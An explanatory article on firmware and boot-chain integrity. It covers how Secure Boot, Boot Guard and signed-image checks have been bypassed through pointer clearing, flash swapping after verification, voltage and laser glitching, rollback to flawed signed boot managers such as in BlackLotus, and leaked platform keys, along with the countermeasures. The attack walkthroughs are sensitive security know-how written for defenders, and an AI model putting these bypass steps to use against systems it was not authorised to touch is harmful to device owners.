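A designer can protect the list of checked regions by hard-coding it in the verifier. This is simple, but the verifier must then be updated before any release that changes the layout. Alternatively, each image can carry its own list, provided the digest always covers the exact copy that the verifier reads. Regions can then move between releases without a verifier update, and an attacker who edits the list invalidates the signature.

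Signed documents in XML, a text format that programs use to exchange data, have had the same problem. *XML Signature Wrapping Still Considered Harmful* (2021) explains that a signature can identify the signed part of a document by a label. An attacker can move that part elsewhere and put an unsigned replacement in the usual place. The code that verifies the signature follows the label to the original, while the application reads the replacement, just as the BMC verified K and ran K′.

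U-Boot, an open-source bootloader common in embedded devices, had a similar flaw in its signed images. The signing tool wrote a list, called "hashed-nodes", of the parts included in the digest, and U-Boot used this list to decide what to verify. *FIT* (Rini, 2026) pointed out that the signature did not cover the list, so an attacker could edit it. NVD's *CVE-2026-33243* records that the flaw also affected another bootloader, barebox, and that it was present in U-Boot for more than twelve years, from version 2013.07 until 2026.04.

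The U-Boot developer Simon Glass wrote a fix after Apple's security team reported the flaw, and Binard (2026), in *u-boot*, adapted it for an earlier version. When U-Boot verifies an image, it now ignores the image's list and builds its own from the settings that determine which kernel and other parts it is about to start. It skips only a few settings known not to refer to such parts, so if developers later add a new kind of part, U-Boot will check it by default. A mistake is then more likely to make U-Boot reject a genuine image, which somebody will notice, than to leave a part unchecked for years.

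## How can a check be skipped, or made to examine something other than what runs?

An integrity check can also fail because the machine skips the comparison or runs bytes other than the ones it compared. Researchers have defeated checks by clearing a value in memory, starting a program along a path that has no check, swapping the contents of a memory chip after the check, and briefly lowering a processor's voltage.

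### Clearing the pointer to the verifier

Before a PC's firmware starts a boot program, it calls a routine that verifies the program. It finds this routine through a pointer, a place in memory that holds the routine's address. In the open-source reference code that many PC makers adapt, the pointer is called gSecurity2. If it contains zero, the loading code treats the routine as absent and loads the program unchecked. The pointer therefore works as an unintended on/off switch for Secure Boot.

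The flaw CVE-2025-3052, in a maintenance tool from the computer maker DT Research, let an attacker set this pointer to zero. Binarly's *UEFI Secure Boot bypass* explains that the tool reads an NVRAM variable named IhisiParamBuffer, treats the contents as a memory address, and writes several fixed values, some of them zero, near that address. An attacker with administrator rights can choose the address so that a zero lands on gSecurity2. They then set the PC to run the tool at the next restart, followed by an unsigned program of their own. The tool passes its signature check and clears the pointer, and the firmware loads the unsigned program without checking it. The attacker needs no physical access. As with Hydroph0bia, the Secure Boot lists don't change, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

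Most PCs accept the tool because Microsoft signed it with the key it also uses for shim, the program that lets Linux start under Secure Boot. In *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass via misused NVRAM variable* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published DT Research's explanation that the company meant the tool only for its own computers, whose Insyde firmware locks IhisiParamBuffer against changes. The tool was safe on those computers. But Microsoft's signature covered only the tool's code, so an attacker could take the tool to any PC that accepted Microsoft's key and lacked the lock, and then put any address they liked in IhisiParamBuffer.

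Microsoft found the flaw in several versions of two DT Research tools, and 14 digests were added to dbx, the Secure Boot deny list, to block them. This protects only machines that receive the new list. Binarly argues that the only reliable fix is to remove the faulty code, because an NVRAM variable can contain anything. Firmware developers could also make the check fail when the pointer is empty. That would stop this attack, but an attacker who can write anywhere in memory would probably look for another target.

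### Starting a program by another path

Many PCs and servers include the UEFI Shell, a command-line tool that can change memory in this way by design. It runs before the operating system, and technicians use it for diagnosis and repair. Its commands can display and overwrite physical memory. Makers often store it in the same flash chip as the firmware, and many try to prevent access to it while Secure Boot is on by removing its boot entry, the item in the firmware's start-up menu that launches it.

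Stas Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, found a way around this precaution. According to CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass Secure Boot* (2026), an attacker who could change the boot configuration could create several entries for the Shell. Because of a logic error, the firmware did not remove them all, so the Shell could still start. It could then automatically run the attacker's script, which could overwrite the values in memory that Secure Boot depends on and start unsigned code.

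Secure Boot did not stop the Shell itself because of where it was stored. Insyde says in the note that a PC may run code from some areas of the firmware without a signature, on the assumption that the maker put everything there. Only the hidden menu entry then kept an administrator from using the Shell, which can rewrite memory.

GIGABYTE, which uses AMI's firmware, tested AMI's patch by creating redundant entries and confirmed that it removes every match. Cisco reported a variation of the problem on its servers. In September 2026, CERT/CC listed four companies as affected, two as unaffected and 16 as unknown.

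The patch still depends on the firmware recognising every boot entry that leads to the Shell. Leaving the Shell out of the chip is safer because no boot entry can then reach it, and Insyde believes most of its customers do this. An attacker may still be able to supply a copy. Binarly (2025) found 30 UEFI shells that firmware from seven manufacturers would run with Secure Boot on, nearly all because they matched a manufacturer's certificate in db, the allow list.

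Designers can also leave a path unchecked because they think of it as a continuation rather than a new start. Hudson's *Sleep Attack* describes PCs whose makers did not properly protect the steps for waking from sleep. On those machines an attacker could bypass Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first firmware a PC runs, even though the check worked when the machine was switched on. Designers can avoid such gaps by putting the check in the routine that every path must use to run code, instead of guarding each path separately.

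### Changing the data after the check

Boot Guard is supposed to protect a PC even from someone who can rewrite its flash chip. When the PC starts, code from Intel verifies the signature on the first part of the manufacturer's firmware and then runs that part. TechCentral.ie's *Intel firmware boot verification bypass enables low-level backdoors* (2019) reports that Peter Bosch, a computer science student, noticed a gap in this process while trying to install coreboot on a laptop. In May 2019, Bosch and the firmware researcher Trammell Hudson presented an attack that changes the firmware after the signature check, according to HITB's *Now You See It* (2019), the abstract of their talk.

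The usual safeguard is to check and run a protected copy, but at this early point the PC's main memory is not working yet. According to Bosch's account on pbx.sh, Intel's code uses the processor's cache, a small memory inside the chip, instead. The code sets the cache never to discard anything, then checks the firmware in flash. Reading the firmware for the check also loads it into the cache, without a separate copy instruction, and the processor then runs this protected copy.

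This worked until the firmware had started main memory and no longer needed the cache as a substitute for it. The firmware then switched the cache off while still running, and the processor fetched its next instructions from the flash chip again.

| Stage | Where the processor reads | What the attacker's device supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Flash chip, which also fills the cache | Genuine firmware |
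| First instructions | Cache | Nothing, as the processor does not read flash |
| After the firmware switches off the cache | Flash chip again | Altered firmware |

Bosch found the gap by recording the traffic between the processor and the flash chip and looking for addresses read more than once. For the demonstration, Bosch wired a programmable chip into a Lenovo T460 laptop. The programmable chip waited until the check was over, then redirected reads to a second flash chip holding altered firmware. Once that firmware was running, the programmable chip switched reads back to the genuine flash chip. The laptop started as usual, and its own record of the software it had loaded showed no change.

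Hudson had independently discovered the same problem and made the attack more practical with a device that clips onto the flash chip and supplies the altered bytes itself. Hudson also designed a version the size of a real flash chip, which could stay in the laptop permanently. Bosch told TechCentral.ie that an experienced attacker would need 15 to 20 minutes to swap the chips. That is too slow for mass attacks but fast enough for a laptop left in a hotel room or intercepted during delivery.

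Intel's fix requires firmware to move all of its code and data into main memory and then mark the flash region as absent from the processor's memory map. The second step guards against a developer mistakenly leaving code in flash. Running that code now causes an error, whereas previously the processor would have silently fetched unverified bytes. Bosch makes a similar criticism of the original design, arguing that a protection that isn't explicit in the code is easy to overlook and fails silently when someone breaks it.

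The faulty code was in the open-source reference firmware rather than in Intel's own verifier, so it affected Boot Guard systems generally. TianoCore, the project that maintains this firmware, lists the flaw as CVE-2019-11098 in its advisory *BootGuard TOCTOU*. Each PC maker had to adopt the fix and send it to customers.

Copying the program first is harder on small devices. The ESP32, a cheap chip common in internet-connected appliances, runs programs from an external flash chip because they may not fit in its internal memory. When the security company ONEKEY tested the ESP32, secure boot rejected altered flash at start-up. But when the researchers let the device start from the genuine flash chip and then switched to the altered one, it ran the altered program.

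### Making the processor miss the comparison

Copying, checking and then running the copy still relies on the processor carrying out its instructions correctly. An attacker with physical access can interfere with this by briefly lowering the supply voltage, which may make the processor flip a bit, corrupt an instruction or skip one. This is called a voltage glitch, a form of fault injection. A glitch at the right moment can make the processor skip the instruction that would have rejected a bad key.

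Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used voltage glitching against three generations of AMD server processors in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. These processors contain a small security processor whose first program is in read-only memory. The program loads a public key from the flash chip, computes its digest, and compares that with a digest in the same read-only memory. No one can rewrite this reference value or the code that uses it. The researchers put their own public key in the flash chip and lowered the voltage during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the security processor accepted their key, and then any firmware they had signed with the matching private key.

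The equipment cost about $42. A small controller board monitored the signals on the flash chip to estimate when the comparison was taking place. It sent the voltage regulator a command to drop to a level too low for the processor to work, then cancelled the command before the voltage reached that level, which produced a brief dip. If the dip failed to disrupt the check, the board reset the machine and tried again. On each processor, the first success took under six hours of searching for the right timing and depth. After that, the attack needed no supervision.

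With the best settings, the glitch worked in 6 of 4,653 attempts on the newest processor, or 0.129%, and in 36 of 18,309 on the oldest, or 0.197%. These rates look low, but each attempt took only about three seconds. If p is the chance that one attempt works and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

On the newest processor, each attempt has a probability p of 0.00129 of succeeding, and the board made about 1,100 attempts an hour. The chance of at least one success is therefore 76% within one hour and about 99% within three. In practice, Buhren and Krachenfels waited between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes on average, but the successes were unevenly spread and some waits could be much longer.

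Other chips are easier to glitch. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) lists an attack by the security company NCC Group that skipped a signature check on a MediaTek chip in 15% to 23% of attempts. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used voltage glitching to defeat the boot security of an Nvidia chip found in Tesla's Autopilot (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021). They note that attackers have known the technique since the early 2000s, yet chip makers still seem to forget the countermeasures.

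### Countermeasures against faults

If a program stores the result of a check as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, flipping a single bit turns a failure into a pass. If it treats every value except 0 as a pass, almost any corruption of a stored failure has the same effect. A designer can guard against this by using the eight bits 10100101 for a pass and 01011010 for a failure. All eight bits must then change to turn one into the other, and the device can halt if it finds any other value, which indicates a fault.

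These codes don't help if the glitch skips the instruction that acts on the result. The program should therefore make the comparison more than once and store "failure" beforehand, so that skipping the comparison leads to refusal. Buhren and Krachenfels also list a counter that tracks which steps the program has completed. If the count is wrong at the end, the program has missed something.

Repeating a check would be very effective if each repetition needed its own independent glitch. The chance of defeating two checks in one attempt would be the square of the chance of defeating one, or about 1.7 in a million for the newest AMD processor. At three seconds an attempt, the average time to succeed would rise from about 40 minutes to about three weeks.

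The RP2350, a small controller chip that Raspberry Pi released in 2024, suggests that this calculation is too optimistic. The chip has circuits that detect voltage glitches and halt it. A coprocessor inserts random delays, counts the steps of a program and compares duplicate values. Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip. *Security through transparency* describes four successful entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test these defences. All five attacks required physical access.

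Hextree defeated a repeated check fairly reliably with two electromagnetic pulses from a coil on top of the chip. The pulses disturbed only a small area, so the glitch detectors did not respond. Marius Muench used a voltage glitch. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security through Transparency* that the detectors were set for the chip's normal speed of 150 MHz, but the program he attacked ran on a slower clock. That program handled restart commands. The code that received a command was protected against faults, but the function that carried it out was not, because its programmers assumed that the earlier code had removed anything dangerous.

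Kévin Courdesses fired a laser pulse at a chip just before it computed the firmware hash. The pulse made the chip hash a different piece of data, where Courdesses could put genuine signed firmware. The signature was valid, so the check passed, and the chip then ran the unsigned firmware it should have hashed. On Supermicro's servers, the verifier checked the wrong bytes without an induced fault, because an uploaded table directed it to them.

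Aedan Cullen's attack on the RP2350 shows that a value used to detect faults should be one that the chip would reject as a setting. The chip read a known value, 0x333333, stored next to its security settings, to confirm that the power was steady. If Cullen cut the power to that memory at the right moment, the memory kept returning 0x333333 in place of the settings that followed. The chip accepted this value as a valid setting and switched on debugging, which gives an outsider direct control of the processor.

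Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost of laser attacks. Later revisions of the chip blocked four of the five attacks, but not the one that read the memory cells directly with an ion beam. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* described a new laser attack that re-enabled debugging on the hardened A4 revision, even with the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity.

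Countermeasures therefore make fault attacks slower and more expensive without ruling them out. That may be enough for a computer in a locked room. It is less reassuring when an attacker can buy the same chip and work on it at home, because some secrets extracted from one chip are useful against other machines. Buhren and Krachenfels extracted keys that would let an attacker pass off one AMD processor as a trustworthy one to a remote customer.

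### Failing open and failing closed

A verifier can also work correctly but have no effect, if the machine runs the program even when the check fails. Engineers say such a system fails open, whereas one that stops after a failed or missing check fails closed.

Potocki (2023) reported that many MSI motherboards ran programs that had failed their Secure Boot check. The firmware's "Image Execution Policy" setting determined how it handled such programs, and MSI had set it to "Always Execute" by default. The boards displayed Secure Boot as enabled but started any operating system, whatever its signature. Potocki looked for a similar setting in the firmware of six other makers and found none. TechSpot's *A firmware update made Secure Boot useless for hundreds of MSI motherboards* counts more than 290 affected models and dates the change on one of them to January 2022, a year before Potocki's report.

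MSI replied that it had chosen the setting deliberately so that its customers' PCs would work with any of thousands of different components, some of which have their own built-in firmware. It still promised new firmware with "Deny Execute" as the default.

The worry about compatibility is reasonable, because a strict check can stop a machine that nobody has attacked. A Red Hat bug report describes this happening on version 7 of the company's Linux system. Secure Boot blocked a recovery program that a computer needs if its boot entries disappear, so a computer that lost its entries could not start. Some virtual machines started only after someone dismissed several error messages. Updates to the deny list carry a similar risk. CERT/CC warned that the update against CVE-2025-3052 could prevent some systems from starting, and that owners might have to update the allow list first.

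Failing closed is still the better choice for the code that starts a computer. People notice an outage and repair it, whereas owners of the MSI boards had no sign that anything was wrong. An attacker who could disable a machine by making it refuse to start can usually disable it in other ways, such as by erasing the disk.

The more serious danger is that an organisation sends a faulty list to thousands of computers and all of them refuse to start. It can reduce this risk by testing each new list on a few machines first and keeping a recovery program that the list still allows. Failing open makes sense mainly where stopping would do more harm than running unapproved code, as with some medical equipment, and then the device should raise an alarm.

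Software should treat a missing check the same way as a failed one. The loading code in CVE-2025-3052 continued when the verifier was absent, and software that loads AI models without verifying them has no step at which it could refuse.

Owners cannot tell from a Secure Boot status of "enabled" how a machine will respond to an unsigned program. The NSA advises organisations to check the actual Secure Boot configuration against what is normal for such machines. The most direct test is to try running an unsigned program and confirm that the machine blocks it.

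## Why can an old program with a valid signature defeat the check?

A signer computes a digital signature once from a program's bytes, and the signature still verifies ten years later, even if someone has since found a serious flaw in the program. The signature shows who approved the program, but not whether they would still approve it today. To check that, a verifier needs another reference value, such as a current list of withdrawn approvals or the lowest version that is still acceptable.

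If the check doesn't also reject outdated versions, an attacker can replace current software with an older version that has known flaws. This attack, called rollback, works because the older version's signature is still valid, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or change the stored keys. The same attack works with a superseded AI model.

### The allow list and the deny list

Secure Boot lists what it trusts in db and what has been revoked in dbx, which takes precedence. Most PC makers put four Microsoft certificates in db, according to ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*. Two, from 2011 and 2023, are used to verify the programs that start Windows. The other two, from the same years, are used to verify other companies' boot programs, such as recovery tools and shim.

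Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that db and dbx can each hold digests and certificates, and that any holder of a key exchange key can update either list. Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble* reports that 99% of the firmware images it analysed included Microsoft's key exchange key. Microsoft can therefore withdraw an approval on almost any PC by sending a signed update to dbx.

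An out-of-date deny list fails open. If dbx lacks a flawed program, the PC starts as usual and nobody notices, whereas if db lacks a genuine program, the PC refuses to start it and somebody complains.

### Baton Drop, BlackLotus and BlackX

The flaw CVE-2022-21894, known as Baton Drop, is in Windows Boot Manager, which the firmware starts to load Windows. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) explains that an attacker can make the boot manager discard its copy of the Secure Boot lists. Without the lists, the boot manager should stop, but a flawed version continues.

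Microsoft corrected the code in January 2022. The update put a new boot manager on each PC's disk but did not revoke the old ones, so firmware would still accept an old file if somebody put it back.

BlackLotus, a bootkit that went on sale on criminal forums in October 2022 for $5,000, exploits this. An attacker with administrator rights runs an installer that copies an old boot manager to the EFI System Partition, turns off BitLocker disk encryption and another Windows protection, and restarts the PC. The firmware then checks the old boot manager, finds the 2011 certificate in db and no matching entry in dbx, and runs it.

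BlackLotus uses the flaw only once. While Secure Boot is not being enforced, it adds its own key to the Machine Owner Keys, an extra allow list that shim consults. At later restarts, shim accepts BlackLotus's programs because they match that key, while Secure Boot is still switched on and appears to be working. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (2023) showed that this worked on a fully patched copy of Windows 11.

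The attack still worked three years later, when the security company Kaspersky found a similar bootkit, BlackX, in attacks on diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan in early 2026. All the victims had fully updated copies of Windows, according to Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026). Kaspersky attributes the attacks, with medium confidence, to APT41, a Chinese-speaking hacking group. TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop* reports that BlackX contains parts of BlackLotus that were missing from source code leaked in 2023. Its makers had probably reverse-engineered BlackLotus or bought the full code.

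Kaspersky told CNews, in *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила кибератаки на диппредставительства в Центральной Азии* (2026), that its product stopped BlackX from disabling security software and installing spyware. Kaspersky has a commercial interest in that claim. It also found that a fully updated PC can still be vulnerable to Baton Drop. This finding is more important, and it is consistent with Microsoft's instructions.

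### Why revocation takes so long

Those instructions are in Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has revised many times. They describe four changes:

1. Add the 2023 certificate to db.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new key.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to dbx, which ends trust in every older Windows boot manager.
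4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware.

Windows updates since July 2024 have included all four changes. Windows makes the first two automatically on some PCs, but an administrator has to turn on the third. Until they do, the PC will still run a boot manager with the Baton Drop flaw.

Microsoft could in principle have left the 2011 certificate alone and added the digest of each flawed boot manager to dbx, but firmware typically provides only 32 kB for the list. Each SHA-256 entry takes 48 bytes, 32 for the digest and 16 to identify who added it, so the list can hold fewer than 700. In 2020, blocking bootloaders with one set of flaws in GRUB 2, the usual Linux bootloader, took 10 kB for 150 digests and three certificates, according to Red Hat developers whom ESET quotes. The NSA warned that there were more boot managers with the Baton Drop flaw than dbx could hold. If administrators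 blocked some of them, BlackLotus's developers could switch to one that wasn't blocked.

In May 2023 Microsoft tried to get around the space limit with a separate signed policy that specified which versions Windows boot managers should block. A variable in the firmware locked this policy in place, so that Windows would not start if someone removed the policy. Microsoft then found several ways to bypass the protection and decided to revoke the whole certificate.

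One certificate takes up little space in dbx, but it blocks good programs along with bad ones. Recovery drives and installation disks made with an older boot manager stop working, and people usually discover this when they need to use one. Microsoft also lists machines on which the change causes problems. Some virtual machines fail to start afterwards, certain HP computers need new firmware first, and Microsoft blocks the change on PCs with Qualcomm firmware because of known faults. An owner cannot undo the revocation while Secure Boot stays on, even by erasing the disk. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to test one machine of each type before applying the change more widely.

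These are good reasons not to revoke the certificate on every PC at once, but they are weaker for a PC that already has the new certificate, a new boot manager and up-to-date recovery media. A Kaspersky researcher said that administrators extremely rarely do anything more after installing an update, and that Microsoft's instructions were hard to find on its website. Attackers can take advantage of this inaction. Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before it makes the revocation automatic, but Infobae reported in November 2026 that it had still not given a date.

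Even when Microsoft revokes a program, the updated revocation list (dbx) may not reach every PC. Windows PCs get the list from Microsoft, Linux PCs get it from a separate update service, and many PC makers copy it from the UEFI Forum's website. Binarly found that the UEFI Forum's list fell behind Microsoft's in July 2024 and stayed behind for six months. By January 2025, it had 596 entries, while Microsoft's had 643. Almost 60% of more than 5,000 recently released firmware images contained an outdated list.

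The entries can also be wrong. In 2022 the UEFI Forum tried to revoke two drivers by adding ordinary digests of the whole files. Firmware leaves out the part of the file that holds the signature when it calculates a program's digest, so these entries could never match, and the drivers remained usable for more than a year. Binarly's article wrongly says that every boot manager with the Baton Drop flaw went into dbx, which both the NSA and Microsoft contradict.

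### Eleven forgotten shims

An old program with a valid signature passes the check until someone revokes it, and forgotten programs don't get revoked. In July 2026 ESET described 11 old versions of shim, all signed by Microsoft, that an attacker could use to get past Secure Boot on most PCs. They came from Linux systems, diagnostic tools and other products, including software made for Finland's national school-leaving exams. An attacker with administrator rights could bring a copy of the shim, so the PC did not need to have any of these products installed.

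Each shim contains a certificate belonging to the company that distributes it. Firmware verifies the shim with Microsoft's certificate, and the shim verifies the next program with the certificate it contains. This lets a Linux distributor release new bootloaders without asking Microsoft to sign each one. But by signing a shim, Microsoft also in effect approves every program the distributor has signed. For some of these shims, there were close to a hundred such programs.

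ESET demonstrated the danger with a shim from Oracle Linux. The shim accepts a copy of GRUB 2 from Oracle Linux 7.1, which has a flaw, public since 2015, that lets a command load an unsigned operating system kernel. The attacker copies the shim, GRUB 2 and their own kernel to the EFI System Partition and restarts the PC. The firmware correctly verifies the shim, and the shim correctly verifies GRUB 2, but GRUB 2 then runs the attacker's kernel without checking it. The attacker does not have to discover a new flaw or write a complicated exploit.

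The shims also had a flaw in their revocation check. A signed program records the length of its signature in two places. The code that verified the signature used one value, while the code that looked for a revoked certificate used the other. An attacker could change the value used by the revocation check so that it examined meaningless data and found no match. Shim's public source code had included a fix for about ten years, but the fix did not change copies that Microsoft had already signed.

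ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft added their digests to dbx on 9 June. There may be other such shims. Since 2017, volunteers have reviewed new shims in public before Microsoft signs them, but there is no complete record of those it signed earlier.

### What happened when the certificates expired

Microsoft's 2011 certificates had expiry dates in 2026, which might seem to solve the problem of old programs. Notebookcheck gives the dates for three of them:

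| Certificate from 2011 | What it verifies | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Microsoft's changes to db and dbx | 24 June 2026 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | Other companies' boot programs, including shim | 27 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | Windows boot managers | 19 October 2026 |

Firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a boot program, as ESET explains, so a certificate stays trusted as long as it is in db and not in dbx. Boot managers with the Baton Drop flaw therefore still ran after their certificate expired on 19 October. If firmware had enforced the date, PCs that had not yet received a new boot manager would have failed to start from that day.

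The expiry did affect PCs that lacked the 2023 certificates. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that these PCs start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but no longer get new protections for the start-up process, including new boot managers and additions to dbx. The expiry has therefore left old programs trusted on these PCs and made them harder to revoke.

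### PKfail: when the private key is public

Even an up-to-date dbx gives little protection if an attacker holds a key that can change it. In July 2024 Binarly revealed that many PCs had this problem, which it named PKfail. Somebody working for several device makers had put a platform key, including its private half, in a public code repository in December 2022. Schneier, in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, quotes a report that more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro relied on that key. Security Boulevard reported that more than 800 models had exposed private keys.

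An attacker with administrator rights and the published private half of this trust anchor could sign a new key exchange key, then use that key to add their own certificate to db or remove entries from dbx. The firmware would accept each change because its signature was valid. Unlike in Hydroph0bia, the attacker would not have to overwrite a protected value.

Adding the exposed key to dbx would not help, since the attacker could remove it. The PC maker has to replace the platform key, usually through a firmware update that each owner has to install.

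### Windows Downdate: an altered list of instructions

Attackers can also roll back the operating system. In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, demonstrated a tool called Windows Downdate that used the Windows update process to bring back old flaws.

Windows first verifies the files in an update, then writes a list of actions for the next restart, such as replacing one file with another. Windows protected the update files but did not verify this list, and an administrator could change the setting that stored the list's location. Leviev pointed the setting to a different list, which made Windows replace current parts of itself, including its kernel, with older versions.

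The older files were genuine and had valid Microsoft signatures, so checking each one revealed nothing wrong. Windows also still reported that it was fully updated. An attacker could rewrite the instructions that determined how the machine used the signed files, as with the table in Supermicro's firmware images.

### Minimum versions and rollback counters

A minimum version number is a more compact way to withdraw approval than a list of digests. The maker gives each program a security version number v, which its signature covers, and the device stores the lowest acceptable number, m. The verifier accepts the program only if

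its signature is valid AND v ≥ m

Suppose a maker has released 40 builds of a boot manager, all with a security version of 3 or lower, and someone finds a flaw in all of them. The maker releases a corrected build with version 4 and raises the minimum accepted version, m, from 3 to 4. All 40 old builds then fail the check because their versions are below the minimum. Blocking them by digest would have used 1,920 bytes of dbx. The maker raises the security version, v, only for security fixes, so ordinary releases can share a number.

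The stored minimum m is also a reference value. If an attacker can reset it to 3, the newest flawed build passes again, because 3 ≥ 3 and its signature is still valid. If the attacker can reset m to zero, they can choose any of the 40 flawed builds. Engineers therefore often store m in a rollback counter, which is meant only to go up.

The fourth change in Microsoft's instructions works this way. When the boot manager starts, it compares its own number with the minimum and stops if the number is too low. Boot managers from before 2024 do not contain this code, so raising the minimum does not protect against Baton Drop. An administrator still has to revoke the 2011 certificate.

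Linux has a similar gap. Since version 15.3, shim has enforced minimum versions for itself and the programs it loads, under a scheme called SBAT. A minimum version is reliable only if the component that enforces it cannot be rolled back, but firmware starts shim without consulting SBAT. ESET points out that an attacker could install the old version 0.9 shim from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2, together with a copy of GRUB 2 that SBAT has since blocked. The old shim would load that copy because it predates SBAT.

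An attacker with access to the firmware menu could also reset Microsoft's minimum. Windows stores it in dbx, along with the revoked 2011 certificate, and many PCs have a menu option that restores the Secure Boot lists to their factory settings. Microsoft recommends this option for a PC that will not start after the revocation, but warns that it leaves the PC vulnerable to bootkits. The reset might attract attention, because a current boot manager will not start if the factory version of db lacks the 2023 certificate. The attacker could avoid this by restoring an old boot manager at the same time.

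To prevent such resets, some chips store the counter in fuses, which the chip can blow but cannot restore.

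## Where on a device can a reference value be kept out of an attacker's reach?

Fuses suit a rollback counter because it only has to go up. Other reference values need to change in other ways, or not at all. Designers choose among five main kinds of storage for these values, listed here from hardest to easiest to change.

| Storage | Who can still change the value | How to repair a mistake |
|---|---|---|
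| Read-only memory (ROM) | Nobody, once the manufacturer has made the chip | Replace the chip |
| One-time-programmable fuses | Software that can reach the fuse controller, but only from 0 to 1 | Retire the value and use a spare, if there is one |
| Flash locked until the next reset | Code that runs before the lock goes on, or someone with a device clipped to the chip | Install a signed update |
| Variables that accept only signed changes | Whoever holds the signing key, or code that can get around the check | Send a signed change |
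| Ordinary writable storage | Any administrator | Write the correct value |

### Read-only memory and fuses

A manufacturer fixes the contents of ROM when it makes the chip, so software can't rewrite them. AMD's security processor keeps the digest of a public key in ROM, which is why Buhren and Krachenfels had to disrupt the comparison instead of changing the digest. HCD-iTC's *HCD0010*, a clarification of security requirements for office devices such as printers, uses "immutable" to mean only that nobody can change the value in the field by a method the manufacturer intended. Memory can meet that definition even if someone with laboratory equipment could alter it.

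A fuse stores one bit, which starts as 0 and can change permanently to 1. ROM is the same in every chip of a given design, but fuses let each computer maker that buys the chip store the digest of its own key.

Software that can reach the fuse controller may be able to blow more fuses after the device is sold. Suppose the stored digest is 0110. An attacker can change it to 0111, 1110 or 1111, but not to 0010, because a blown fuse can't be reset. To substitute their own key, they would need one whose digest has a 1 everywhere the stored digest does. About half the bits of a 256-bit digest are 1s, so finding such a key would take about 2^128 tries, which is infeasible. A blank row of fuses lacks this protection, because an attacker can write any digest into it.

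An attacker could still do damage by setting one more bit of the digest to 1, which can make the machine permanently reject its genuine key. For OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* requires an early stage of firmware to lock write access to the fuses, so that malicious code running later cannot disable the chip.

### Locked flash, signed variables and ordinary storage

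Firmware is too large for fuses and changes too often for ROM, so manufacturers keep it in flash memory, which software can rewrite. Early in each start-up, the firmware can set a hardware lock that stops the operating system from rewriting the flash until the next reset.

The firmware must still be able to install updates. According to *Signed Capsule Update*, part of the documentation for the open-source reference firmware EDK II, the update code runs, with its keys, either in main memory before the firmware locks the flash or in a protected area of memory from which firmware can still unlock it. This works only if the firmware sets the lock at every start, including when the machine wakes from sleep. In a May 2017 draft of NIST's firmware guidelines, Regenscheid therefore requires the protection to be either permanent or active before any code outside the update mechanism runs.

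Some values, such as the Secure Boot lists, have to change while the operating system is running. A firmware interface can check that a new value is well formed, but Regenscheid points out that malicious software can use the same interface to make an incorrect change that is still well formed. For example, an attacker's certificate has the same format as a genuine one. Secure Boot therefore also requires changes to be signed. This helps only if every write goes through the code that checks the signature, which was the difficulty 9esec had with coreboot.

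Ordinary writable storage doesn't protect a reference value by itself, as Hydroph0bia showed. But it can safely hold a public key if the machine compares the key with a digest stored in fuses before using it.

### A boot chain, step by step

In an example device, the flash chip contains a public key P, two loaders and an operating system kernel. The attacker can rewrite all of the flash. The device's fuses hold a 32-byte digest d, which the manufacturer computed from P.

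| Code that is running | What it verifies | Reference value | Where the reference value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROM code | Public key P | Digest d | Fuses |
| ROM code | First loader | Public key P | Flash, already verified |
| First loader | Second loader | Public key Q | Inside the first loader |
| Second loader | Kernel | Public key R | Inside the second loader |

When the device starts, its ROM code copies P from flash into memory inside the chip, computes H(P), and stops unless

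H(P) = d

The ROM code then copies the first loader into the chip's memory, uses P to verify its signature, and runs it. The first loader does the same for the second loader using Q, and the second loader does the same for the kernel using R.

Suppose the attacker replaces the kernel with K′. The second loader rejects K′ because its signature does not verify under R. The attacker could replace R with their own key, but R is part of the second loader, so the first loader would then reject the second. Replacing Q would change the first loader, and the ROM code would reject it. The attacker could sign the altered first loader with a new private key and replace P with the matching public key P′. The ROM code would still reject P′ because H(P′) does not equal d, and the attacker cannot reset the fuses that store d.

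Only d needs special storage, because every other reference value is inside something the device has already verified. Its 32 bytes, stored in 256 fuses, can protect firmware of any size, including a 16 MB operating system. This works because a SHA-256 digest has the same length whatever the size of its input, and each verified item can contain keys or digests for more items. Since d is the digest of a key rather than of the firmware, the manufacturer can sign new releases without changing the fuses.

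Although the digest is small, the device still has to read and hash every byte it is going to run, so larger firmware takes longer to check. As in AEGIS, a mistake in any stage also exposes the later stages.

### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's guidelines, SP 800-193, apply this approach to all the firmware in a computer, including the firmware in disks, network controllers and graphics processors. Regenscheid's final version dates from 2018, and NIST's website still lists it.

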